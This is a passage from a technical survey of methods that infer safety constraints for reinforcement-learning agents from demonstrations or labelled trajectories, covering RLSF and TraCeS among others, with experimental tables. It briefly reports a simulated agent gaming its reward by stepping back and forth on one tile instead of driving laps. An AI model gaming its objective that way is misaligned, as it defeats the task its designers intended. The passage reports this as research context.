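Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what a learner can establish with certainty. If the demonstrator can move at most a distance Δx in one time step, the learner can be sure only about states within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. For example, any shortcut through the middle of a large puddle also crosses its edge, so a ban on the edge cells alone would explain why people walk around it. The known reward also affects what the learner can infer. If it depends only on path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration provides no information about its surroundings, because no alternative is shorter.

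### Searching for a small set of constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible explanations by adding constraints to maximum-entropy IRL. Let X be a set of forbidden states and actions. A trajectory that avoids X has probability

P(ξ | X) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(X),

and any other trajectory has probability 0. Z(X) adds up exp(β R) over the trajectories that X still allows, so forbidding a tempting trajectory makes all the remaining ones more probable.

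If C and D are the only routes and β = 1, a person with no constraints takes D with probability 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018. If C is off limits, the probability is 1. Each trip along D therefore multiplies the odds of a constraint on C by about 56, but the trip is equally likely under all seven ways of forbidding cells on C.

The likelihood is highest when X removes as much probability as possible without forbidding anything in the demonstrations. Taken literally, this means forbidding everything the person did not do. One remedy, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes in its statement of the problem, is a penalty on the size of X. Finding the best combination of constraints would take too long in all but small problems, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search:

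1. Start with no constraints.
2. Find the single state, action or feature whose removal would eliminate the most remaining probability without contradicting a demonstration.
3. Add it to X, unless it improves the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour by less than a set threshold. In that case, stop.

They prove that after any number of rounds, X eliminates at least 63% as much probability as the best set of that many constraints.

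In a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the search selected only real constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the search matched the observed behaviour closely but selected many false constraints.

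Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first used ordinary IRL to learn a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The search detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three free cells.

This method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If someone takes route C once in 100 trips, the data have zero probability under any X that forbids C, so a single lapse rules out the correct constraint. In maximum-entropy IRL, by contrast, occasional lapses helped the learner find the size of the grass penalty. The formula is also exact only when each action's outcome is certain.

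### Learning a constraint with a neural network

The greedy search examines states and actions one at a time, which is impossible when they are continuous. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 indicates how permissible action a is in state s. Multiplying the outputs along a trajectory gives ζ(ξ), so one forbidden step makes the whole trajectory unacceptable.

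Training alternates between two steps. First, constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much of the known reward as possible while avoiding whatever ζ currently forbids. The second step updates ζ with the gradient

(average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the learner's trajectories).

This raises ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where only the learner goes. When the learner finds another shortcut that the demonstrator never used, the next update makes that shortcut less permissible. A further term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

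In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto certain tiles of a track and was supposed to drive laps. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on a single tile and outscored the demonstrator. With the learned constraint, it performed as well as the demonstrator on the intended task. The method also matched the demonstrator on two simulated walking robots that had to stay on one side of a line.

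A comparison method based on imitation learning did equally well in these tests, but not when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints to two other robots, a simple point-like robot with a different reward and a four-legged walker with two legs disabled. Only the new method's constraints allowed these robots to perform at the demonstrator's level. The constraints from the imitation method, and from a plain classifier trained to separate demonstrations from unconstrained behaviour, forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than if they had ignored the constraints.

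These methods evaluate each state and action separately, while *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic constraints, which can also depend on the order of events.

### One constraint from several tasks

Even if the learner prefers small constraint sets, a single task provides little evidence against an over-broad constraint. Suppose the yard has 100 cells and the learner sees only deliveries along route D, which uses nine of them. Forbidding the other 91 would fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the courier could then deliver almost nowhere else. If people also demonstrate deliveries to other addresses in the same yard, every cell they use must be allowed.

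Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, formulate this as a game. There are several tasks, each with its own known reward rᵢ, and all of them share one unknown cost function c. Write eᵢ for the demonstrator's policy on task i, πᵢ for the learner's, and J(π, f) for the expected total of f under policy π. The game is

max over c, min over the πᵢ, max over the λᵢ ≥ 0 of Σᵢ [J(eᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)].

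Each λᵢ weights the cost against the reward in task i. The learner tries to outperform the demonstrators, and the constraint player looks for a cost that penalises the learner's behaviour but not theirs. In practice, the algorithm alternates between training a constrained policy for each task and choosing a new c, from a given class of functions, that best separates the learner's policies so far from the demonstrators'. Because the same c applies to every task, the constraint player cannot put a high cost on a cell that any demonstrator uses often.

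Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. Any amount by which the policy violates the true constraint more than the demonstrator does shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee covers the demonstrated task and doesn't imply that the learned constraint is the true one.

Recovering the true constraint exactly would take far more evidence. One sufficient condition is to have as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, with the constraint lowering the reward each of them can get. For a yard of 100 cells with four moves, that means 400 demonstrators. A weaker result is more useful in practice. If old and new tasks come from the same distribution, a learner that has seen enough tasks will, on average, do nearly as well and nearly as safely as the demonstrators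 on new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the trajectory length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so broke the constraint. With demonstrations of all ten tasks, the learner matched the demonstrators' reward and safety within one round and approximately recovered the maze over time. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed.

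### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Even ideal data may not reveal the constraint that the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish two sets of states:

- The *failure set* F contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as those in which a car is touching a tree.
- The *backward reachable tube* of F, written BRT(F), contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. For every way of controlling the system from such a state, some disturbance, such as wind, would drive it into F sooner or later.

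The tube always includes F itself. For a car moving fast towards a tree, it also includes the last few metres in which braking and steering can no longer prevent a crash.

A careful driver avoids those last few metres as well as the tree. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies for avoiding F are also the best policies for avoiding BRT(F). A policy that never reaches F must stay out of the tube, since entering it makes reaching F inevitable, and any policy that stays out of the tube also avoids F. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same whichever set the demonstrator was trying to avoid.

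Their second result describes what an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' game would learn. In the first round there is no constraint, and the learner gets a bonus for varied behaviour, so it visits every state with some probability. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, the best classifier for telling the two apart gives a state s the score

log(how often the learner visits s / how often the demonstrator visits s).

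This score is infinite exactly on BRT(F). The assumption about the demonstrator is strong, though combining many tasks makes it more plausible. If the demonstrations leave out some safe states, those states also get an infinite score, so the learned region is larger than BRT(F).

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The agile version could reverse quickly enough to escape any disturbance. The other could reverse at only 0.1, while disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis, so it could not always avoid the obstacle once it was heading straight towards it. For each version, they used about 200 demonstrations with different start and goal positions, and computed the true tube separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraint resembled the tube in both cases. For the agile car, the tube was almost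 the same as the obstacle, while for the other car both the tube and the learned constraint were clearly larger. They suggest that the methods have seemed to recover the failure set because agile robots are common in this research.

This affects whether a robot can use a constraint learned from a different one:

- From an agile robot to a sluggish one, the constraint transfers well. It is close to the failure set, and a sluggish robot that plans to avoid F will keep the extra distance it needs.
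- From a sluggish robot to an agile one, the constraint is too cautious, because it forbids states from which the agile robot could still escape.
- From a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, the constraint is again too cautious. The sluggish robot keeps its own safety margin around a region that already includes one.

In theory, transfer makes a robot too cautious rather than unsafe, although the extra margins may leave it with no permitted route. The successful transfers in Anwar and colleagues' experiments are probably compatible with this, because their constraint was a line that the robots should not cross, and the tube extends only slightly beyond the line for robots that can stop quickly.

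Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This overlap should be closer to the failure set. For a robot with the same dynamics as the demonstrator, however, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it contains the states the robot must avoid to stay safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same multi-task game to train a control barrier function, which helps a controller keep a system inside a safe region.

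### Using optimality conditions

The methods that alternate between policies and constraints usually need a lot of trial and error, during which the learner may break the real constraint. Another approach gets more information from the demonstrations themselves. If a demonstrator does as well as possible under a constraint, their behaviour must satisfy the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which hold at the best solution to a constrained optimisation problem under mild assumptions.

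Suppose a driver's reward r(v) rises with speed v, and an unknown speed limit θ requires v − θ ≤ 0. The KKT conditions say that some multiplier λ ≥ 0 satisfies

r′(v) = λ and λ(v − θ) = 0.

The multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the driver. If the driver stays at 50 km/h even though going faster would raise the reward, r′(50) is positive, which makes λ positive, so the limit θ must be exactly 50. If 50 km/h is the speed the driver likes best, r′(50) is 0 and we learn only that θ is at least 50. For a whole trajectory, the conditions also include multipliers for the dynamics, which link each state to the next.

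This approach typically requires a known formula for the dynamics and a known form for the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) relaxed both requirements in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They fitted a neural network to the transitions in the demonstrations and used it in place of the known dynamics. When the form of the constraint is known except for one number, a single demonstration can then be enough to estimate that number. For a simulated running robot that had to stay above a position of −3, the estimate was −2.98. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere with a squared radius of 64, it was exactly 64. For a four-legged robot with the same limit as the running robot, the estimate was much worse, at −2.05, apparently because the demonstrations satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

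### Imagining better trajectories

When the form of the constraint is unknown, the conditions give little information about states that the demonstrator never visits. The main method of Zhang and colleagues, *Counterfactual KKT* (CF-KKT), fills this gap by imagining alternatives:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Make 64 altered versions of the demonstrator's actions and use the learned dynamics to predict where each would lead.
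3. Score each version by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still available from its final state.
4. Keep the versions that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions, and train a constraint network to treat them as violations.

The same network must also classify the demonstrations as safe and approximately satisfy the KKT conditions on them. No robot carries out the imagined actions.

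The reasoning is the same as for the courier's rejected shortcut. If the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, any alternative that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it and done better. Real predictions contain errors, so Zhang and colleagues checked the imagined trajectories against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the trajectories the method kept contained a real violation. Many violations appeared only after several steps. For the running robot, no trajectory broke the position limit at the first step, but 83% were beyond it by the last.

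The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns a constraint without exploring but requires a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. In four two-dimensional mazes, the researchers divided the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions by their combined area, so a perfect match would give 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For both methods, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so the test mostly measured whether a method found the region's location rather than its size. When a planner used the learned maps, 4% to 9% of time steps violated the constraint with CF-KKT, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

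The five simulated robots were a harder test. This table shows the average number of violations per 1,000-step episode over ten training runs.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Running robot, limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
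| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every task and earned more reward on the second and third. However, the running robot and the walker still broke their constraints on more than 5% of steps. CF-KKT learned its constraint from safe demonstrations alone, but Zhang and colleagues then trained every method's policy on the dataset that may contain violations, using the learned constraint to filter it.

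The method needed both parts. A network trained only on imagined trajectories ranked states by danger well but rejected every transition in the second dataset, so the robots earned very little reward. A network trained only on the KKT conditions was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

### Benchmarks, noisy demonstrations and random dynamics

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks in which the other cars followed recorded traffic. The demonstrators were trained agents, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. The table shows the percentage of trajectories in which the resulting policies violated the true constraint.

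| Task | Imitation-based | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Two-legged walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimming robot | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

The maximum-entropy method comes from Anwar and colleagues. Liu and colleagues introduced the variational method, which learns a probability distribution over constraints and requires the agent to satisfy every constraint sampled from it, much as worst-case planning does in inverse reward design. The variational method had the best overall balance of safety and reward, but no method was consistently best. The imitation-based method often had the lowest violation rate, but it earned far less reward on several tasks.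 On the highway with a speed limit, for example, its reward was −19.3, compared with −0.9 for the variational method.

These figures come from demonstrations without violations. To test the methods on noisy demonstrations, Liu and colleagues had the demonstrators take some random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies then broke the constraint more often and earned less. The imitation-based method and the plain classifier were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%. Unlike the greedy search, its network can give a state an intermediate score, so one bad demonstration doesn't rule out a constraint completely.

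Random dynamics did less damage. Most methods still worked when normally distributed noise was added to the result of every action, until the noise reached a certain level. A moderate amount even helped the maximum-entropy method and the plain classifier by leading them to learn stricter constraints. On the highway, using two constraints instead of one hardly changed the violation rates, but the agents earned much less reward.

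### The dependence on a known reward

Liu and colleagues explain that these methods assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour. Someone may take route D because C is forbidden, or because they prefer a shady path or enjoy a longer walk. If the known reward leaves out such a preference, the learner will infer a forbidden cell on C. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as possibly wrong, whereas constraint inference attributes every departure from that reward to a constraint or random error.

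A learner can also go wrong by mistaking a penalty for a constraint. The courier's true reward penalizes wet cells but doesn't forbid them, so the teacher with two yards took the dry detour in one and crossed the water in the other. A learner looking for a hard constraint would conclude from the first yard that water is forbidden and from the second that it is allowed. Ordinary IRL with a feature for water could explain both choices, and some researchers use it to find constraints.

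Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT with a learned approximation in place of the exact reward. When they trained the approximation only to predict the reward's values, violations rose to about two to six times their level with the exact reward, depending on the robot. Training it to match the reward's gradients too reduced violations on every task. Both versions learned from the true reward, so the experiment shows how sensitive the method is to small errors, but not how it would perform if the reward were unknown.

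It is still common to assume that the reward is known. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine expected reward and estimated safety in one score for each action, but they take the reward as observable. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need a known reward. It treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and allows the agent only mixtures of behaviour it has already seen. Such an agent could repeat deliveries that people have demonstrated, but might do very badly on a new one.

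## Learning a safety classifier from labelled trajectories

A safety classifier learns from trajectories that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. As with comparisons, people can often judge trajectories that they could not demonstrate. The trajectories can come from any policy, including a bad one, whereas constraint inference needs demonstrations that respect the constraint.

Suppose the courier's parcels come in cardboard boxes that survive two wet cells but not a third. The recipient accepts or refuses each parcel and gives no reason. In the terms of a constrained MDP, each wet cell has a cost of 1 and the limit κ is 2, except that the limit now applies to every trajectory instead of to an average. The label of a trajectory ξ is

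y(ξ) = 1 if C(ξ) ≤ κ, and y(ξ) = 0 otherwise.

The learner sees y but knows neither the cost function nor the limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives a driving example in which both would be hard to write down. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole. The time it spends outside the lane is easy to measure, but how much is acceptable depends on the speed, the weather and the reason for swerving. An observer can still say whether the drive as a whole was acceptable.

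### Why one bit per trajectory is hard to use

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by making some actions more likely and others less likely. If a recipient refuses a parcel after a 20-step trip, the label doesn't show which step ruined the box. Penalizing every step equally would discourage many harmless moves. Algorithms for constrained MDPs also require a cost at every step. The learner therefore has to solve a credit assignment problem before it can use the label to train a policy.

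Another difficulty is that the policy keeps changing. A classifier trained on the courier's early trips may be accurate on similar trips, but a better policy might take a short cut over a loading ramp that no labelled trip used, and the classifier's score for the ramp would be unreliable. Reward models trained only on early comparisons had the same problem. Two of the methods below therefore alternate between training the policy, labelling some of its new trajectories and retraining the classifier.

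Some methods turn signals of danger into explicit rules, but the ones here train neural networks that output scores.

### Giving every step its trajectory's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that each state-action pair is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. Its method, *reinforcement learning from safety feedback* (RLSF), assumes that the reward and the limit on how much cost a policy may incur are known. An evaluator reviews whole trajectories or shorter segments and marks each one unsafe if it contains any unsafe step.

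Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that action a is safe in state s. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

P(segment is safe) = p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(s_k, a_k).

The obvious approach, choosing p to make the evaluator's labels as likely as possible, fails on long segments because the product of the per-step probabilities collapses towards zero. An untrained network that gives each of 500 steps a probability of 0.5 gives the whole segment a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

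RLSF instead copies the segment's label onto each of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. Some of these labels are wrong. An unsafe step always gets the right label, since every segment that contains it is unsafe, but a safe step gets whichever label its segment has. With unlimited data, the best classifier is

p(s, a) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two numbers count how often the step appears in segments marked safe and unsafe. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if p is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise.

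Suppose that any wet cell is unsafe for the courier, and that a dry gate leads both to a puddle and to a dry path. If 60 of 100 trips through the gate continue into the puddle, the gate has p = 0.4 and gets a cost of 1, although it is harmless. If 40 do, it has p = 0.6 and gets a cost of 0. The puddle has p = 0 in both cases.

Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost of a policy is never below its true cost. Any error is therefore on the cautious side, and a policy that stays within the threshold under the inferred cost also does so under the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels, data on every state and action, and a classifier that reaches the optimum exactly. A neural network trained on a few thousand trajectories meets these conditions only approximately.

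The excess caution can greatly reduce reward. Raising the threshold to compensate improved results in a task where a simulated car drives in circles. But the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the bias, and nobody knows the bias in advance. Shorter segments also help, and one-step segments remove the bias, but the evaluator then has to label every step. Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments in 7 of their 14 tasks. In four of these, the robot touched small obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be informative. In the three driving tasks, early policies were so unsafe that the evaluator would have marked every longer segment unsafe.

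### Asking only about new trajectories

An evaluator cannot watch everything the agent does during training, so RLSF sends them only *novel* trajectories to label. It converts each state to a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and records which codes have appeared in labelled trajectories. A new trajectory is novel if it contains at least a set number of states with unseen codes. The number of queries falls as the policy settles into familiar states, without a fixed schedule. In a comparison with about 2,000 queries per method, this worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about.

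Queries like these correct underestimated costs better than overestimated ones. The policy visits regions whose inferred cost is too low, where the evaluator's labels correct the estimate, but it avoids regions whose inferred cost is too high, so those errors persist. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason policies became overly conservative when the learner discarded its older labels.

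RLSF needed between about 650 and 7,900 labelled trajectories per task. By the researchers' count, it came within roughly 80% of the performance of the best run of an algorithm given the true cost in 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. They also trained a four-legged robot using a cost function learned with a simple point-like robot, after leaving out information specific to the robot's body. The four-legged robot stayed within the limits on both tasks and earned somewhat less reward than when trained with the true cost. A script generated all the labels using the true cost, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well RLSF would work with labels that contain human mistakes.

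### Constraints that depend on history

RLSF gives a wet cell the same cost whether it is the first on the trip or the third. With the cardboard boxes, only the third wet cell ruins the parcel, and the courier's position doesn't show how wet the box already is. Low and Kumar (2024) address such cases in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*. *Non-Markovian* means that the current state and action are not enough to determine whether a step is safe.

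The safety model is a recurrent neural network that processes a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the steps so far. At each step it estimates the probability that the step is safe, given the state, the action and the summary. The product of these probabilities is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The policy also receives the summary, so it can learn to act more cautiously after two wet cells than before the first.

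Low and Kumar tested this on rules about recent behaviour. For example, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit, and a rolling ball could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, they recorded about 400,000 trajectories from an agent learning without any constraint and labelled them with a script. The trained models classified 97% to 99% of trajectories correctly.

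Policies trained with these models learned to behave safely, with a target of 90% acceptable trajectories. Policies that weren't given the summary did worse on three tasks but still reasonably well on most. The researchers suggest this is because the current state often gives some indication of the past. A robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago.

A person could not label 400,000 trajectories the way a script can. This model also learned only from data collected beforehand and got no new labels as the policy changed.

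### Splitting the probability of acceptance into steps

Low and colleagues kept the recurrent network in TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) and combined it with new labels during training. They assume that once a trajectory becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. This assumption fits a ruined cardboard box but would not fit one that can dry out and recover.

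A label can describe a whole trajectory or a *prefix*, which is the part of the trajectory up to some step. If the first 20 steps of a trajectory are labelled acceptable and the first 40 are labelled unacceptable, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

Let p̂_t be the estimated probability that the trajectory has not violated the constraint by step t. The *credit* of step t is the factor by which that step changes the probability:

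q_t = p̂_t / p̂_{t−1}.

For the first step, q₁ = p̂₁. Multiplying the credits cancels everything except the last probability, so for a trajectory of T steps

p̂_T = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

Because violations are irreversible, the probability can never rise as the trajectory gets longer. The network enforces this by keeping every credit between 0 and 1.

Suppose a four-step trip has credits 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The estimated probability that the trip is still acceptable is 1 after the first step, 0.2 after the second, and 0.1 after the third and fourth. The last step has a credit of 1, even though the box is probably ruined by then, because the step adds no evidence of a violation.

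To compute a credit, the network compares its summary of the trajectory before and after the step. It outputs a probability distribution for log q_t that covers only negative values, and draws a sample from it. Training then minimises the *cross-entropy* between predictions and labels:

loss = −Σ [y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)].

The sum has one term for each labelled trajectory or prefix. The loss is small when accepted trajectories have p̂ near 1 and refused ones have p̂ near 0.

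Chirra and colleagues found this kind of likelihood too unstable to fit directly. Low and colleagues prevent extreme values by keeping log q_t from falling below −7 at any step, and they train on labelled prefixes as well as whole trajectories. They report stable training on tasks with 1,000 steps.

### From an acceptance rate to a limit on cost

The designer doesn't have to know κ but does have to choose d, the share of trajectories that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues used d = 0.9 in their main experiments. With p̂ in place of the unknown true label, the requirement is

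E[q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T] ≥ d,

where the average is over the policy's trajectories. Algorithms for constrained MDPs cannot use this directly, because they need a cost that adds up over steps. Logarithms turn products into sums, but here the logarithm would have to move inside the average. *Jensen's inequality* says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

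log E[q₁ × … × q_T] ≥ E[log q₁ + … + log q_T].

If the right-hand side is at least log d, the left-hand side must be too. Now define the cost of a step as c_t = −log q_t, which is never negative. The requirement becomes

E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ −log d.

This is an ordinary constrained MDP, with a learned cost and a limit that follows from d. In the example, the credits 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give costs of 0, 1.61, 0.69 and 0, for a total of 2.30. For d = 0.9, the limit on the average total cost is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so this trip's total is almost 22 times the limit.

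If all its other trips have zero cost, the policy could still take a trip like this about once in every 22 trips under the new limit, compared with once in nine under the original requirement. The difference grows as the classifier becomes more certain that a trip is unsafe. For a trip with p̂ = 0.001, the new limit allows one in 66 and the original requirement about one in ten. Jensen's inequality therefore makes the learner more cautious than d suggests.

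Low and colleagues prove that this gap is at most Var(p̂)/(2ε²), where ε is the smallest value p̂ can take. They acknowledge that this bound can be very loose. Log q_t can be as low as −7 at each step, so a four-step trip can have p̂ = e⁻²⁸, which makes the bound about 10²⁴ times the variance.

The extra caution does not protect against a classifier that is wrong. The derivation assumes that p̂ is accurate on the current policy's trajectories, which change during training.

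In the experiments, an existing algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian trained the policy. It gives the learned cost more weight while the policy exceeds the limit and less while the policy is within it. As in Low and Kumar's earlier method, the policy receives the network's summary of the trajectory so far.

### Choosing trajectories to label

TraCeS asks for labels on trajectories whose predicted total cost is uncertain relative to its size. The network's distributions give a mean and a standard deviation for the total, and the system ranks trajectories by

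standard deviation of total cost / mean of total cost.

Suppose two trips both have a standard deviation of 0.2, with mean costs of 2.3 and 0.2. The ratios of standard deviation to mean are about 0.09 and 1, so the system selects the second trip for labelling. The first is almost certainly unacceptable, but the second could be acceptable or unacceptable.

In a test with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, this rule kept the average cost within the hidden limit on all 12 tasks. Random selection exceeded the limit on two tasks, one with a hopping robot and one with a rolling ball. It stayed within the limit on the other ten, sometimes with a lower cost than the rule.

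### Results on twelve tasks

The 12 simulated tasks had three kinds of rule. Robots had to stay inside boundaries while circling in the Circle tasks and between two boundaries in the Run tasks, and the four walking and hopping robots had to keep below a speed limit. Each step that broke the rule had a true cost of 1, and a trajectory was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. A script used this cost to label the trajectories, but TraCeS was given neither the cost nor the limit of 25.

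Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF, which was given the limit, and with a simple baseline that had to estimate both a cost ĉ for each step and a limit κ̂. The baseline predicts acceptance with probability logistic(κ̂ − Σ ĉ). Many pairs of cost and limit give the same predictions, since adding the same amount to the limit and to every trajectory's total leaves the difference between them unchanged. Each entry in the table gives the reward, the true cost and the number of labelled trajectories, averaged over eight training runs. RLSF's published code did not support the Run tasks.

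| Task | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 / 1.6 / 3,244 | 40.2 / 25.3 / 12,000 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 39.9 / 2.6 / 3,422 | 40.2 / 22.7 / 12,000 | 41.1 / 19.8 / 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3 / 33.8 / 7,479 | 18.0 / 28.2 / 12,000 | 17.4 / 11.3 / 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 13.7 / 20.2 / 7,601 | 15.3 / 44.0 / 12,000 | 15.2 / 11.9 / 4,341 |
| Ant | 2,221 / 5.8 / 9,036 | 3,097 / 20.3 / 6,000 | 2,885 / 19.5 / 4,657 |
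| HalfCheetah | 2,469 / 0.5 / 4,349 | 2,624 / 99.7 / 6,000 | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 / 20.4 / 6,690 | 1,620 / 284.2 / 6,000 | 1,611 / 17.1 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 / 0.3 / 15,227 | 2,491 / 16.7 / 6,000 | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 |
| AntRun | – | 655 / 33.3 / 6,000 | 591 / 21.4 / 6,521 |
| BallRun | – | 486 / 35.3 / 6,000 | 457 / 24.7 / 2,627 |
| CarRun | – | 569 / 13.3 / 6,000 | 568 / 23.3 / 8,832 |
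| DroneRun | – | 446 / 18.1 / 6,000 | 440 / 13.6 / 3,494 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. The baseline did so on 5, and RLSF on 7 of the 8 it could attempt. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight, but on the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF had a higher reward and a much lower cost. RLSF used more labels on both of these tasks, and almost three times as many on Walker2d. Giving TraCeS 10,000 labels on Walker2d raised its reward only to 2,329, well below RLSF's 2,798. RLSF needed fewer labels than TraCeS on the two PointCircle tasks. On four of the five tasks where the baseline stayed within the limit, it earned more reward than TraCeS.

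The method's target is a 90% acceptance rate, but these results are average costs, which don't show directly whether it reached that rate. On BallRun, for example, the average was 24.7, but many individual runs could have exceeded the limit of 25.

TraCeS and RLSF both started with a model trained on an existing dataset, which the label counts leave out. Without this initial training, TraCeS still met the limit on all four tasks tested but earned less reward. Each trajectory's label in the main experiments also consisted of many bits, one for every 20 steps in the first eight tasks and one for every 5 steps in the Run tasks. Since violations are irreversible, these bits show which short stretch of the trajectory took the total over the limit.

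The original problem, with one bit at the end of each trajectory, was harder. Low and colleagues tested it on four tasks with 5,000 labelled trajectories each. The average cost stayed within the limit on Ant (16.6) and CarRun (6.2), slightly exceeded it on AntRun (26.6), and reached 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

With 1,000 labelled trajectories and the more frequent labels, TraCeS stayed within the limit on every task, although its reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter. The baseline stayed within the limit on only two tasks. In another test, the researchers raised the hidden limit to 50 without giving the learner the new value. Average costs on four tasks were then between 38.9 and 49.9, so the policies had used the higher allowance.

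TraCeS was less reliable when some labels were wrong. It exceeded the limit on Hopper when 5%, 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, and on AntRun and CarRun when 20% were. AntRun's reward also fell by more than a third. Varying d between 0.8 and 0.99 made little difference on most of the four tasks tested, but TraCeS exceeded the limit on all four when d was 0.5.

### Labels from a person

The only human labels in the TraCeS experiments came from a small study with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. A person watched each trajectory and marked whether the robot fell within 150 steps. The researchers turned off the task reward so that the policy learned only from these labels. They collected 100 labelled trajectories for each of three random seeds.

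The annotator then judged ten new trajectories per method and seed without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 trajectories (66.7%) with TraCeS, 15 (50.0%) with RLSF and 10 (33.3%) with the simple baseline, but the results varied considerably between seeds. A fall is easy to recognise, so the study didn't test the vaguer judgements that motivated the method, such as whether a driver left the lane for too long.

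### What the credits measure

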